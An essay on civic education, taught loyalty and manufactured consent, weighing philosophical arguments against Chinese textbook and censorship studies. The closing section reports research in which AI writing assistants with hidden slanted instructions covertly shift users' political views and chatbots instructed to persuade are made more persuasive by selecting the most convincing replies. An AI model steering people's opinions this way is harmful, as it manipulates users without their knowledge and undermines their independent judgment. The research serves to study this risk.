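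The traits Galston lists for citizens in general are tolerance, a work ethic, willingness to adapt to the market, obedience to law, loyalty, and courage, by which he means readiness to fight and die for one's country. Brighouse accepts tolerance but thinks many of the others make citizens subservient to the state. The list also seems longer than peace requires. People who tolerate their neighbours, obey most laws and accept losing elections could keep a country orderly without any particular enthusiasm for its founders.

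Galston later gave a shorter argument for the link between order and loyalty. According to Cato Unbound's *A Peculiarly Virulent Expression of Self-Love* (2008), he replied to George Kateb, a critic of patriotism who grants that we need the state, that any beliefs and traits that help government provide security are "ipso facto instrumentally justified, as civic virtues". But usefulness isn't enough to justify a trait, because the trait may do too much harm or there may be a better way to get the same result. The loyalty drug would help a government provide security, and so might a habit of informing on one's neighbours.

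Galston recognises such costs in *Expressive liberty, moral pluralism, political pluralism*. He writes that liberal democracies rely on cultural and moral conditions they cannot take for granted, but that to remain liberal they must also protect a sphere in which people act on their own sense of what gives life meaning. He asks what to do when these aims conflict, a question that would not arise if whatever served security were automatically justified. He also claims less for loyalty in his recent work. Galston (2018), in *In defense of a reasonable patriotism*, argues that decent, and especially democratic, politics can happen only in separate political communities. This is a reason to have countries and perhaps to care about one's own, but it doesn't require anyone to leave the slaves out of a lesson on Jefferson.

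### MacMullen and Tyler on why people obey

MacMullen gives the fullest defence of the claim that reasoning cannot make enough people law-abiding. He rejects the view that schools should teach basic values and then let pupils assess each law for themselves. Boot quotes his complaint that this view "expects people to be both geniuses and saints". They would need to be geniuses because the point of a law is often hard to see, especially when it exists to coordinate the behaviour of strangers. They would need to be saints because a person who asks whether a rule applies to him tends to decide that it doesn't. For example, a driver late for work can easily think of a reason why the speed limit on a particular road is too low.

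According to Hippe, MacMullen would instead have schools teach pupils that they have a duty to obey the law unless something weightier overrides it, and encourage them to trust that a law may have good reasons they can't see. Schools would also form a habit of compliance strong enough to make breaking the law uncomfortable. Teachers would routinely tell stories in which obeying the law is wise and admirable and breaking it is almost always wrong, so that pupils learn to disapprove of people who break it.

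MacMullen admits that such pupils may accept unjust laws and refuse to join justified civil disobedience. He thinks this drawback is often worth accepting, but he accuses Galston of neglecting it. He also limits the proposal to long-established liberal democracies whose rules treat everyone with roughly equal concern. Boot reports the obvious objection that such compliance does nothing to make the state legitimate. MacMullen can accept this objection, since he values the compliance for the order it brings.

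Hippe challenges MacMullen with Tom Tyler's research on why people obey the law. According to Tyler, the great majority obey when they see the authorities as legitimate, and they see them as legitimate when the authorities follow fair procedures. Tyler is describing people's beliefs about an authority, which may differ from its actual moral standing. If he is right, a city whose residents ignore court summonses should first look at how its courts treat the people who turn up.

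Tyler's findings also bear on the manufactured-consent objection. Obedience that depends on fair treatment will fall if the treatment gets worse, so fair procedure is a merit-sensitive influence. A state could then obtain much of the order it needs without teaching heroic history. Hippe adds that such obedience gives officials a reason to be fair, and that teaching pupils to obey out of habit might weaken that incentive. An unfair court would have less warning that something was wrong, because people would keep obeying it.

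Hippe considers that MacMullen might answer that people call a procedure fair when it serves their interests. Hippe replies that the judgments Tyler documents are reasonably sound, and that when people do misjudge their institutions, they usually think too well of them, out of conformism. This helps against MacMullen, but it also weakens the case for merit-sensitivity, because people who overrate the fairness of their courts could keep obeying even if the courts declined a good deal.

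MacMullen might also say that the people Tyler studied had already acquired habits of obedience at home and at school, and that anomie would spread if schools stopped teaching such habits. Hippe answers that an indiscriminate habit of trust could hardly have taught anyone to tell fair procedures from unfair ones. That seems right, but MacMullen needs only the weaker claim that early habits make people willing to obey once they judge a procedure fair. To test this, researchers would have to compare people who grew up with and without such habits, and Hippe reports no such comparison.

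Other research that Hippe cites suggests that serious crime has other causes. Violence in the family raises the risk that a child will become violent, and a lasting bond with at least one caring person lowers it. The Perry Preschool project, a programme for disadvantaged young children, strongly reduced crime compared with a control group. Stories about admirable compliance seem unlikely to do as much for a child who is beaten at home. Hippe fears that they may even teach pupils to see crime as purely a matter of bad character, and so to look down on groups with high crime rates.

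Hippe suggests that a civics course based on Tyler would explain why fair procedure matters to social order, then ask whether today's courts and police practise it and how they could improve. MacMullen's driver would still be tempted to speed. But none of the evidence on either side concerns loyalty to national heroes. Even if MacMullen is right that too few people obey from reason alone, habits of obedience might be enough to make up the difference, and schools can teach those habits without misrepresenting the past.

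### What happens when pupils learn the rest

Galston assumes that schools can produce lasting loyalty through rhetoric, but Education Next's *Tug of War* argues that attempts to instil civic values in schools are at best ineffective and often undermine the moral purpose of schooling. If so, Galston would be giving up accuracy without gaining lasting loyalty.

In his practical reply, Brighouse grants that teaching heroic history works for a while. But in a free society historians keep publishing, and some citizens will read the accounts that schools left out. These citizens may come to despise the institutions, or the majority whose loyalty rests on falsehoods. Free societies go through periodic crises of legitimacy, and in a crisis agitators from this group could easily tell everyone what the schools had concealed. Brighouse concludes that loyalty is more secure when it rests on informed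 reflection.

He offers no evidence for this, and wartime experience suggests that loyalty can survive on false beliefs for a long time. Callan (2011), in *Patriotism Without Bad Faith*, quotes a list of beliefs typical of American infantrymen in the Second World War who came straight from high school. They thought that America was the best country because it was the only really modern one, and that its tanks were better than any the Germans could make. Soldiers who noticed that German tanks outgunned theirs were demoralised, and the brighter ones had to explain it away in front of the others. Callan calls this bad faith, the habit of hiding unpleasant truths from oneself.

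The example supports both sides, because the false beliefs did make morale more fragile, as Brighouse would expect, but the army kept fighting. The poet Anthony Hecht, whom Callan also discusses, served in the same war. One morning his company's machine guns killed a group of German women and small children who were walking towards them with white flags, and his comrades spent the rest of the day inventing justifications. Hecht said in an interview late in life that it left him without any patriotism. A crisis may therefore tend to destroy the loyalty of people who insist on facing the facts, while others stay loyal by ignoring them. A country would then lose the loyalty of some of its most honest citizens when it most needed their judgment.

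Postwar Germany is some evidence that stability does not require teaching a heroic past. Its schools teach the crimes of the Nazi state in detail, and the Federal Republic has been one of the steadier democracies in Europe. The comparison with the United States is imperfect. Prosperity and foreign alliances also helped Germany, and a new republic can present itself as a break with the state that committed the crimes. That is harder for the United States, because slaveholders such as Jefferson helped found it.

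Callan (1994), in *Beyond Sentimental Civic Education*, objects to a more general view that civic education should aim above all at emotional allegiance to basic institutions and should curb social criticism because it threatens that allegiance. He argues that such education damages the virtues a liberal democracy needs, even if citizens mainly choose representatives rather than take part directly. Galston himself counts the ability to judge candidates' talent and character among these virtues. It is hard to see how pupils would learn to do this from years of stories in which all the important people are admirable.

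Callan developed this critique in his 1997 book *Creating Citizens*. Levisohn (2003), in *Young Patriots or Junior Historians?*, explains that Callan calls an emotion "sentimental" when a person has no right to feel it because she has not earned it through thought and experience. In Galston's history, the emotion rests on a fiction of moral purity. Callan argues that such fictions do moral harm in three ways. They hide the values that the heroes' choices overrode, so pupils are less likely to see that those values might matter now. They encourage equally uncritical stories about other people and institutions. They also make new ideas look like treachery.

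Levisohn thinks Callan has misidentified the fault in the fiction of purity, which is that it is false. A history in which the founders could do no right would be just as sentimental, and a pupil who learned contempt from it would also be paying "with counterfeit money". Levisohn's version of the objection is better suited to answering Galston, because it does not depend on whether the lost values are useful today. But Galston concedes that his history is inaccurate, so he would probably reply that accuracy has to give way to order. Callan's three costs are relevant to that reply, because they are reasons to think that citizens taught this history will make the order worse.

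Callan also recognises that critical reason may be too cold to engage people in politics, which is close to Galston's worry. Instead of heroic history, Callan proposes that teachers and pupils ask "what is best" in their political tradition, reading it with generosity and imagination while admitting what was dominant in it. In American history, the dominant part may be slavery and racism, and the best part emancipation and the struggle for civil rights. Levisohn points out that the question requires the whole story, because nobody can explain why emancipation was admirable without describing slavery.

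Pupils could find something good in almost any country's past, so finding it is little evidence that the present state deserves support. Lessons in which pupils look for the best in that past are merit-sensitive only if pupils also learn how much else there was and may conclude that the best was not very good. Levisohn wants the inquiry to remain open to disconfirmation, but this is in tension with his view that a liberal democratic state may promote its own preservation by endorsing hope in its schools, and need not make room for cynicism there. A pupil who has read the same documents as everyone else and lost hope should be able to say so and still get a good mark.

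### Stability for the right reasons

John Rawls cared about stability too, but he did not think that every kind would do. Two religious groups might tolerate each other only because neither could win a war, and their peace would last until one grew stronger. Rawls contrasts this truce with a society that is stable "for the right reasons", whose citizens support its institutions out of their own sense of justice and can do so from within their different religious or philosophical beliefs. Their support would survive a shift in the balance of power. Rawls did not regard stability as the problem of getting people who reject a conception of justice to comply with it.

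Rawls also explained how such support could arise. People who grow up under just institutions, and who see that they and those they care about benefit from them, tend to come to want to uphold those institutions. This process is merit-sensitive because it depends on the institutions being just and on people recognising that they are. Tyler's findings fit this account fairly well, although fair procedure is only part of what he meant by justice.

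If the goal is stability for the right reasons, the stability reply defends much less than Galston wanted. Heroic history teaches pupils to support institutions because admirable people founded them, and it could win the same support for bad institutions with well-told founding stories. It also fits poorly with the publicity condition. A teacher could hardly tell her class that she had chosen a heroic account of Jefferson over a more accurate one because few of them would become loyal by reasoning. She could openly teach what the courts are for and how citizens can challenge them. She could perhaps encourage some attachment to the courts, so long as it came from seeing them work.

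Galston can object that Rawls was describing how citizens develop a sense of justice in an ideally just society. In actual, imperfect societies, the process works badly or not at all for those whom the state treats worst. If the right kind of support is not available, stability built on stories might still be better than disorder. This is the best case for heroic history, but it justifies the teaching only as a stopgap. A ministry that relied on this argument should be able to say what danger the lessons prevent and what improvement would let schools stop. The lessons also make improvement less likely, because people who revere their institutions are slow to demand better ones.

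### Stable regimes that do not deserve support

If the imagined country that jails its critics and takes farms from a minority now had clean water and Galston's history syllabus in its schools, its education minister could repeat most of Galston's argument. The minister could say that civil war would harm everyone's judgment, that the country needs loyal citizens to avoid it, and that few people will become loyal by reasoning, least of all by reasoning about the farms. The minister could also use the fairness argument, since the families who now work the seized land benefit from the regime and want it to last. On the simple version of that argument, these families owe the regime their loyalty.

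Galston can readily answer that his argument protects an order in which people can exercise their consciences, and a state that jails its critics isn't one. The fairness argument likewise has to start from a fair scheme of cooperation, because nobody owes support to an unjust arrangement merely for receiving a share of its gains. Both answers are sound, but they make the stability reply depend on a prior judgment that the state is reasonably just. In the next generation, adults who learned the heroic version at school will make that judgment. The stability reply therefore has the same problem as the justice reply, which is who decides whether the state is just, and teaching heroic history makes the problem worse by withholding evidence from those people.

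Callan avoids some of this by treating patriotism as a dependent virtue, which has value only when a sense of justice guides it. He also distinguishes two meanings of "country", the state and a community of people living in a place over generations. He thinks love of the state glorifies a mere instrument for securing justice and prosperity for the people. Galston's heroes are meant to confer legitimacy on institutions, so they serve the kind of love that Callan finds sinister.

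Callan's example is Zarah Ghahramani, an Iranian student whom the Islamic Republic imprisoned and tortured for taking part in dissident politics. In her cell she consoled herself that if she survived she would still have Iran, by which she did not mean the government. Her heroes, the medieval Persian poets Hafez and Saadi and the Spanish poet Federico García Lorca, inspired her to protest against the state. Callan argues that such love of country needs no false beliefs about the past. The welfare and dignity of the people justify it, together with a reasonable hope that they can build just institutions.

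Any regime can claim to speak for the community, and Callan notes that a sense of national superiority that resisted the facts helped to sustain the Nazis. But Ghahramani's attachment did not depend on the regime's account of itself, so Ghahramani could turn against it. A school that wanted this kind of loyalty would have to let pupils choose some of their own heroes, and accept that those heroes might be the regime's opponents.

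Free judgment requires only limited order, which also limits how much loyalty a state may teach for the sake of order. People need to be able to disagree without fear of violence. Losers of elections and lawsuits must mostly accept the result, officials must obey the courts, and most people must obey most laws. These are mainly matters of conduct, so a convinced monarchist or a bored teenager can meet the standard. Schools can prepare pupils for it by teaching them how the institutions work and giving them practice in losing votes. Defence in war is the hardest case, since a few people must do much more than what happens to suit them. Even there, the infantrymen might have fought as well for their families and neighbours as for the best tanks in the world.

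The minimum varies between countries. *Civic Education in a Liberal State* (2012) compares liberal institutions to delicate plants that thrive in one climate and wither in another, and opens with John Stuart Mill's remark that every lasting political society has held some fixed point sacred. A new democracy just out of a civil war may need a fixed point more than Switzerland does. But heroes are an unpromising choice for such a country, because each side often sees the other's heroes as murderers. The choice can be divisive even in settled countries. Murphy, writing about American quarrels over how teachers should explain the attacks of September 2001, argues that imposing partisan ideas of civic virtue on pupils violates the trust that public schools depend on.

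MacMullen defends habits of obedience only in long-established liberal democracies, presumably because their laws are more likely to deserve obedience. But those countries are in the least danger of disorder, so they have the weakest case for teaching loyalty to prevent it. The case is strongest in younger or more troubled states, whose institutions have had less time to show that they deserve loyalty. After a civil war, such a state might do better to teach both sides' versions of the war and put its effort into courts that former enemies are willing to use.

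## What a Chinese textbook reform and an internet experiment show

Galston and Brighouse disagree about facts as well as principles. Galston assumes that schools can win lasting loyalty with rhetoric. Brighouse expects some citizens to turn against their institutions when they read what the schools left out. Neither measured these effects, but economists have since measured something close to both in China, where the government rewrote a school subject to change pupils' opinions and blocks many foreign news sites where they might read a different account.

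### New politics books, province by province

Between 2004 and 2010, every Chinese province except Shanghai introduced new textbooks for the last three years of school, including politics textbooks. The education ministry wanted schooling to give pupils "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, compared the old politics textbooks with the new ones, then asked students who had used either set what they thought of the state.

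The word "election" appears twice in the old textbooks and 120 times in the new ones. "Democracy" rises from 11 appearances to 282, while "market economy" falls from 208 to 67. In one new section, pupils read that a government with authority must be under the rule of law, and that China's is. In another, they read that citizens' participation in politics is orderly as long as the Communist Party leads it. A pupil who believed these claims had already judged the state legitimate.

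Each province introduced the new textbooks with the pupils who entered senior high school in a given year. Pupils one year ahead kept the old books and took a university entrance exam based on them. In the spring of 2013, Cantoni and colleagues surveyed undergraduates at Peking University, one of the most selective in the country. Suppose one province switched in 2008 and another in 2010. The researchers take the difference in opinion between students from the first province who entered high school in 2007 and those who entered in 2008, then subtract the difference between the same two year groups in the second province, where both used the old books. This removes any lasting difference between the provinces and any shift of opinion among young people everywhere. The method would mislead if something else in the first province affected only the younger year group. The main results held when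 the researchers allowed for school spending, changes of provincial leader and gradual local trends.

The sample was 1,954 students from 29 provinces, and 1,335 of them had used the new books. About 94 per cent of the sample picked out the textbook cover the researchers expected them to recognise. The table gives the main estimates, mostly in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread. A student who starts in the middle and moves up a quarter of a standard deviation overtakes about a tenth of the others.

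| What the survey measured | Effect of the new books | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government, courts, army and police | +0.25 | Verdict |
| Belief that officials are public-spirited and bribes unnecessary | +0.16 | Verdict |
| Belief that China is democratic | +0.21 | Verdict |
| Doubt that ordinary people judge leaders well | +0.16, borderline | Verdict |
| Doubt about free markets | +9 percentage points | Verdict |
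| Feeling Chinese rather than a world citizen | +0.07, not significant | Disposition |
| Openness to ethnic minorities | +0.06, not significant | Disposition |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16, not significant | Disposition |
| Voting and joining political groups | +0.08, not significant | Conduct |

The new books raised students' trust in particular public institutions but made no difference to their trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organisations or people in general. Trust in a particular court, for example, is largely a judgement about that court rather than a general disposition. Openness to minorities hardly changed, although the phrase "Chinese ethnic group" appeared once in the old books and 100 times in the new. Students were somewhat more willing to marry someone from another ethnic group and somewhat less inclined to trust minorities, but neither result remained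 statistically significant after correction for the number of questions asked. Perhaps such attitudes form before the age of about fifteen, when pupils start the course. The survey also measured national identity with a single question, which may be too crude to detect a small change.

Students from the same province who started high school a year apart grew up under the same courts and police, but those with the new books trusted them more on average. The books therefore changed students' opinion of the institutions, which had stayed the same. This gives the third step of the manufactured-consent objection most of the support it needs, but not all, because the new books also taught facts. Students who used them were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads and for representatives in the People's Congress, which is some reason to rate the country as more democratic.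 Cantoni and colleagues could not separate the effects of information and persuasion, though it is harder to see what facts in a textbook could justify a lower estimate of bribery.

The researchers compared the books with other influences by estimating persuasion rates. A persuasion rate is the share of people who adopt a view because of an influence, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median across the survey questions was 8 per cent, and the rate was above 20 per cent for more than a quarter of them. Earlier research had found rates of 3 to 8 per cent for the American channel Fox News. So the books were persuasive by the standards of the mass media, but on most questions they did not persuade the great majority of those who would otherwise have disagreed.

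These rates suggest roughly how much such lessons weaken consent as evidence. In the invented figures for the loyalty drug, one citizen's approval raised an observer's probability that the state is just from 50 to 80 per cent when nobody had taken the drug. If schools in just and unjust states alike persuade 8 per cent of the people who would otherwise disapprove, the same approval raises it to about 76 per cent. If they persuade 20 per cent, it rises to 70. On these numbers Brighouse's modest conclusion holds, but the damage to the evidence is small. The true damage could be much larger, because the study compares one set of state textbooks with another and so leaves out any effect of the old books, as well as whatever pupils had absorbed in the nine or so years of school before that.

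Students might have repeated exam answers or hidden their opinions. The researchers took most of their questions from existing social surveys, and the answers varied widely. About 65 per cent of students rated their trust in local government at three out of five or lower, which one would not expect from people reciting an approved view. A more serious worry is that only 18.6 per cent of undergraduates completed the survey. In 2014 the researchers sent recruiters to the dormitories with a paper version for 446 students who had not answered the first time, and 347 filled it in. The estimates from the two surveys pointed the same way for 8 of the 12 groups of questions. They differed a good deal on political behaviour and on whether ordinary people can judge their leaders, so the finding on the latter is the least secure in the table. No independent team appears to have repeated the study.

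The effects lasted for some time. The oldest students who had used the new books had left school four years before the survey, but they answered much like the youngest.

### Giving students an uncensored internet

Two of the same economists then studied what happens when students can read what the government censors. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang 2018, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019) describes an experiment with 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, most of them at one elite institution. The researchers set aside 331 students who already used software to get around the government's block on foreign websites. They randomly chose two thirds of the other 1,476 to receive such software free for 18 months.

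Some students with the software, and some without it, also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. For the first two months, they got newsletters that introduced foreign outlets and explained that these often report sensitive events differently. Over the next two, they got four quizzes, each worth $2.50, with answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

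Access to the software alone barely changed what students read about politics. Only 55 per cent of those who received it without encouragement activated it, while 86 per cent of the students who won a free video-streaming account at the same time activated theirs within a week. Regular users spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, more than half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and almost none of it on foreign news sites. The researchers could not see what these users looked at on social media, but the users' opinions of the government stayed close to those of students without the software.

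Encouragement changed this, although the newsletters had little effect until the quizzes began. Students seem to have needed a reason to open the page and read it. Yang told the American Economic Association that "We need to tell people where to look," but the newsletters had already done that. During the quiz months, students who had activated the software read the *New York Times* for 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the quiz payments stopped. At the end of the experiment, about 23 per cent of the encouraged students with access paid to keep it.

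The students read only a little foreign news, but their opinions changed substantially. In April 2017 the encouraged students with access rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale than students who had not read foreign news, a difference of about a fifth. They rated its economic performance 1.25 points lower and its political performance 1.31 points lower. They were also more likely to think that China's economic and political systems needed fundamental change. Students who had viewed the government more favourably beforehand changed their opinions more than the rest. Encouraged students without the software showed almost no change, so the shift cannot have come from students guessing from the newsletters and quizzes what the researchers wanted to hear.

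Chen and Yang also checked whether students were hiding distrust. They asked half the sample directly whether they completely trusted the central government. The other half reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. The share lacking complete trust was 68.9 per cent by the direct question and 69.7 per cent by the list, a difference well within chance. About a quarter of the students dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in every group.

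The encouraged students answered more quiz questions about censored events correctly, but their forecast for the 2017 Shanghai stock index was too low, and their forecast for American growth was further from recent growth rates than the other students' forecast. They had mostly read one newspaper. Their new distrust was merit-sensitive where that paper's choice of stories depended on what the Chinese government had done, but they had exchanged one slant for another where the choice depended on what foreign readers expect to read about China.

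It is harder to say whether this reading undid the effect of the politics books. Undergraduates in 2015 had mostly entered high school in 2009 or later, so most of them must have used the new books. But they had also grown up with a censored press, and the experiment could not separate the two influences. There is a hint in the textbook study that such reading may not undo the books' effect. Students who followed foreign media held different political opinions from those who didn't, but the researchers could not detect a difference in how much the new books had changed the two groups' opinions. Those students may have read too little to undo the lessons, or the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

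### Civics teaching in democracies

The best recent trial outside China is by the political scientist Anja Neundorf and her colleagues. They randomly assigned people in 33 countries to watch a three-minute film about either democracy or space exploration, according to a brief from the German political foundation FES. Of those who watched the space film, 81 per cent thought it important to live in a democracy, compared with 85 per cent of those who watched the democracy film. The share who rejected every type of authoritarian rule rose from 38 to 44 per cent, and the share with a liberal understanding of democracy rose from 54 to 60 per cent. Active political participation barely changed, from 34 to 36 per cent. The effects were still measurable after ten days.

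Ten days is a short time, and films are a poor substitute for years of lessons. The films also promoted democracy in general, and a citizen can value democracy while thinking her own country practises it badly. They are closer to a civics lesson on why votes matter than to the Pledge of Allegiance. A trial of the Pledge would have to measure whether pupils who recite it judge their own government more favourably, and the films were not designed to test that.

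Longer programmes have a more mixed record. *The impact of adult civic education programmes in developing democracies* (Finkel 2013) draws on four evaluations of programmes sponsored by the American aid agency. Participants knew more about politics, felt more able to influence it and were more politically active, and some of these gains lasted. The programmes were much less likely to change tolerance, support or trust. Kenya is a partial exception. UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's institute for development economics, reports that among people who lived through the ethnic violence after a contested election, those who had already attended civic education were more willing to consider the views of other ethnic groups.

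Research on schools is even less settled. Many educators recommend an open classroom climate, in which pupils discuss disputed questions and feel free to disagree, and Brighouse's proposals would require one. *Associations Between Open Classroom Climate and Political Knowledge*, a meta-analysis presented in April 2026, begins by noting that earlier estimates of the climate's effect on knowledge vary widely and that many are null, partly because researchers define and measure it differently.

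Effects also differ between groups of pupils. According to Education Progress' *Civic education can shape young citizens' political behaviour*, a 2022 study by Weinberg found that the cumulative effect of civic education raised participation only among white students. A study of American students found that courses critical of the status quo raised participation among Black and Latino students in a way that traditional courses did not. This fits Merry's report that poor and minority pupils tend to disengage from conventional citizenship lessons. However, participation is not the same as consent, since a pupil may vote more because she trusts the system less.

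### What the results do to the replies

The inevitability reply starts from the claim that every state shapes its citizens' attitudes, and the textbook study supports that claim for schoolbooks. But the researchers measured the effect by comparing two syllabuses, and officials had chosen when to replace one with the other. So officials could decide how much the state shaped opinion and in which direction. Evidence like this also moves ministries a little closer to the position of Carolyn, the expert cafeteria manager.

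Levine's competition reply does worst on this evidence. Most of the students in Beijing ignored a rival source that was within reach, even when it was free. This makes China a fairer test of the reply than it might seem, even though the state censors many of the rival voices the reply relies on. Chen and Yang think that low demand, as well as the block, keeps the censorship working. Word of mouth did not make up the difference, since a student who learned of a censored event told a given roommate about it only about 12 per cent of the time.

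The reply is stronger in a democracy, where newspapers can advertise and critics of the government appear on television whether or not anyone looks for them. It still needs evidence that pupils hear these critics, since what pupils read may differ greatly from what is available to them. Chen and Yang suspect that temporary encouragement would also lead people without censorship to read more news and keep reading it. Sceptical teachers may be getting rarer too, since FES reports that teachers increasingly censor themselves for fear of political controversy.

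The disposition reply assumes that schools can form habits of mind and leave verdicts to the citizen. In China the opposite happened, at least at the age when pupils took the course: their opinions of particular institutions shifted, while their attachment to the country and attitudes to minorities barely changed. Finkel's adults also kept much the same level of tolerance. Schools may still be able to form dispositions earlier, since Gutmann's example concerns six-year-olds. But a defender cannot assume that a politics course for teenagers mostly teaches dispositions just because its designers say it teaches values.

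The internet experiment does give some support to Brighouse, who wants schools to direct pupils' criticism at the values the schools themselves teach. The quizzes, in effect a small homework assignment, changed students' views when free access and a list of foreign outlets had not. This suggests that merely mentioning the state's critics in a lesson will do little, and that pupils have to read the critics for themselves. The students with the most favourable views changed most, and these are presumably the pupils whose consent a critic would find most doubtful.

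The evidence on the stability reply is mixed. Galston needs taught loyalty to last, and it was still there four years after school. This counts against the sweeping claim in Education Next that attempts to instil civic values are at best ineffective. He also needs loyalty to keep order, but Cantoni and colleagues have only an indirect estimate of that effect. In a separate survey of educated Chinese adults, people with more trust in local officials were less likely to have joined a demonstration or refused to pay taxes. From this, the researchers estimate that the new books might make students 15 to 20 per cent less likely to do such things. The estimate assumes that trust causes the conduct, and that the link between them is the same for the students as for the surveyed adults. If it is right, the books would reduce protest whether or not the protesters had a just complaint.

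Brighouse predicted that people who discover what schools concealed may turn against the state, and trust did fall sharply among the students who read foreign news. These students were no more likely to report protesting, but the share who planned to apply to graduate schools abroad rose by 13.5 percentage points, from 21 per cent. A regime might tolerate that more easily than a crisis of legitimacy, even if it lost some of its best-informed citizens. Few students would have read the news without encouragement, so a government that teaches a flattering history may never face the backlash that Brighouse expects.

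The justice reply is a claim about what makes a state legitimate, and no survey could refute it. The textbook study bears on a further question, who is to judge whether the state is just. Citizens judge whether their courts are fair and their officials honest partly from a general impression of them, and the new textbooks improved that impression while the courts and officials stayed the same.

This evidence comes largely from students at one or two universities. Cantoni and colleagues think this could bias the results in either direction. Peking University admits people who excel at learning what is in textbooks, which would make the effect on them unusually large, but it also has a liberal reputation, and sceptical students may be harder to persuade than other Chinese pupils. The results are also harder to apply elsewhere because Chinese pupils study the politics books closely for an entrance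 exam that helps decide which university will take them. An American civics class rarely carries such stakes, and its textbook may differ from the one in the next state, so a smaller effect there would be unsurprising. The Pledge starts with much younger children and contains almost no information, so an estimate for fifteen-year-olds reading about elections is very weak evidence of what reciting it does.

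## AI writing aids and chatbots that shift political opinions

The new Chinese politics books were printed, so anyone could count how often the word "democracy" appeared in them. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types. Its influence is harder to inspect because each user sees different text, and some of that text ends up in what she writes under her own name.

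Suppose a seventeen-year-old uses a writing aid built on such a model to write an essay on whether her country should lower the voting age to sixteen. When she types "Sixteen-year-olds are", the aid might suggest "easily influenced" more often than "old enough to pay tax", and she can accept it with one keystroke. If she asks for evidence, she might get accurate findings on how little teenagers know about politics and nothing on how many of them vote where they can. The aid might frame the reform as a question about the quality of elections, when it could equally be a question of fairness to young workers. If she types in her doubts, she gets a reply tailored to each. This could move her towards keeping the present age without the aid producing a sentence in favour of it.

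AI models can have a political slant that their makers didn't intend. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 212 political issues and 3,916 kinds of writing request from real conversations with AI systems into about 2.5 million prompts. The models tested had very similar slants on the vast majority of issues, so a student who switched to a rival product would often get the same slant. Slanted suggestions also affect what people write. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which people wrote more positive reviews when given positive suggestions, and Indian authors who wrote with an AI system described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms.

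People may write something without coming to believe it. Even if their opinions do change, this damages consent less if they changed their minds for reasons they could check than if they never noticed the change. A shift that fades within a week also matters less than one that lasts.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggested text from GPT-3, an OpenAI model several generations older than today's. The researchers used a hidden instruction to make the suggestions favour social media for one group and criticise it for the other. When a participant argued strongly for the opposite side, the suggestions began to agree with her, so the researchers hid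 a second instruction just before her latest sentence. The experiment therefore tested a strong, deliberate slant, and a mild, accidental one might have less effect.

Participants who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to argue for its side in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had seen favourable suggestions said that social media was good for society, against 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided. Critical suggestions shifted opinion by a similar amount the other way. Few participants let the assistant write for them. On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole. Even five-sentence posts that took four to six minutes to write leaned towards the assistant's side.

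Participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If the arguments in its suggestions had persuaded people, the posts would probably have drifted that way gradually. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that some people infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing. Few participants noticed the slant. Among those who probably agreed with the assistant beforehand, 10 per cent thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who probably disagreed, 30 per cent did, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Participants took the survey within minutes of writing, so the result doesn't show how long the change lasted.

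Several of the same researchers then asked whether a warning would protect people. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 2,582 people. Participants wrote about more openly political questions, such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote, while an assistant offered suggestions that favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Most did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

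The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. The assistant also had more influence than a static list of arguments, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole effect. Scientific American reports that attitudes moved even among people who used none of the suggested text. Perhaps a warning gives people too little to work with, because knowing that suggestions are biased doesn't tell them how much to correct for it. Pupils who had practised spotting slanted suggestions over a course of lessons might do better, but the experiments did not test that.

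### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

A chatbot can also argue for a position openly, so the user can at least see which way it leans. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is probably the largest study of such conversations. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models that had been instructed to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average shift was 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation. The positions were politically balanced, so the side a participant heard did not depend on which side had the better case.

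In each conversation the model also had instructions to use one of eight strategies. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and so did deep canvassing, a campaigning technique that relies on sympathetic listening. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

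In these experiments, giving the model information about each user added only about 0.4 points to a shift of 8.5, though many people fear that AI systems will use such information to tailor their arguments. Conversation mattered much more, since talking to a model had 41 to 52 per cent more effect than reading a 200-word message that the same model had written. Part of that difference may come from the amount of text, but the results suggest that a model persuades people more by responding to what they say than by using personal information about them.

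Training also made the models more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least a dozen candidate replies would change a person's mind most, and sent only that reply. This raised the effect of freely available models from 7.3 to 9.6 points, and a small freely available model trained this way matched or beat GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. A political party or a ministry would therefore not need the most advanced AI to run a persuasive chatbot.

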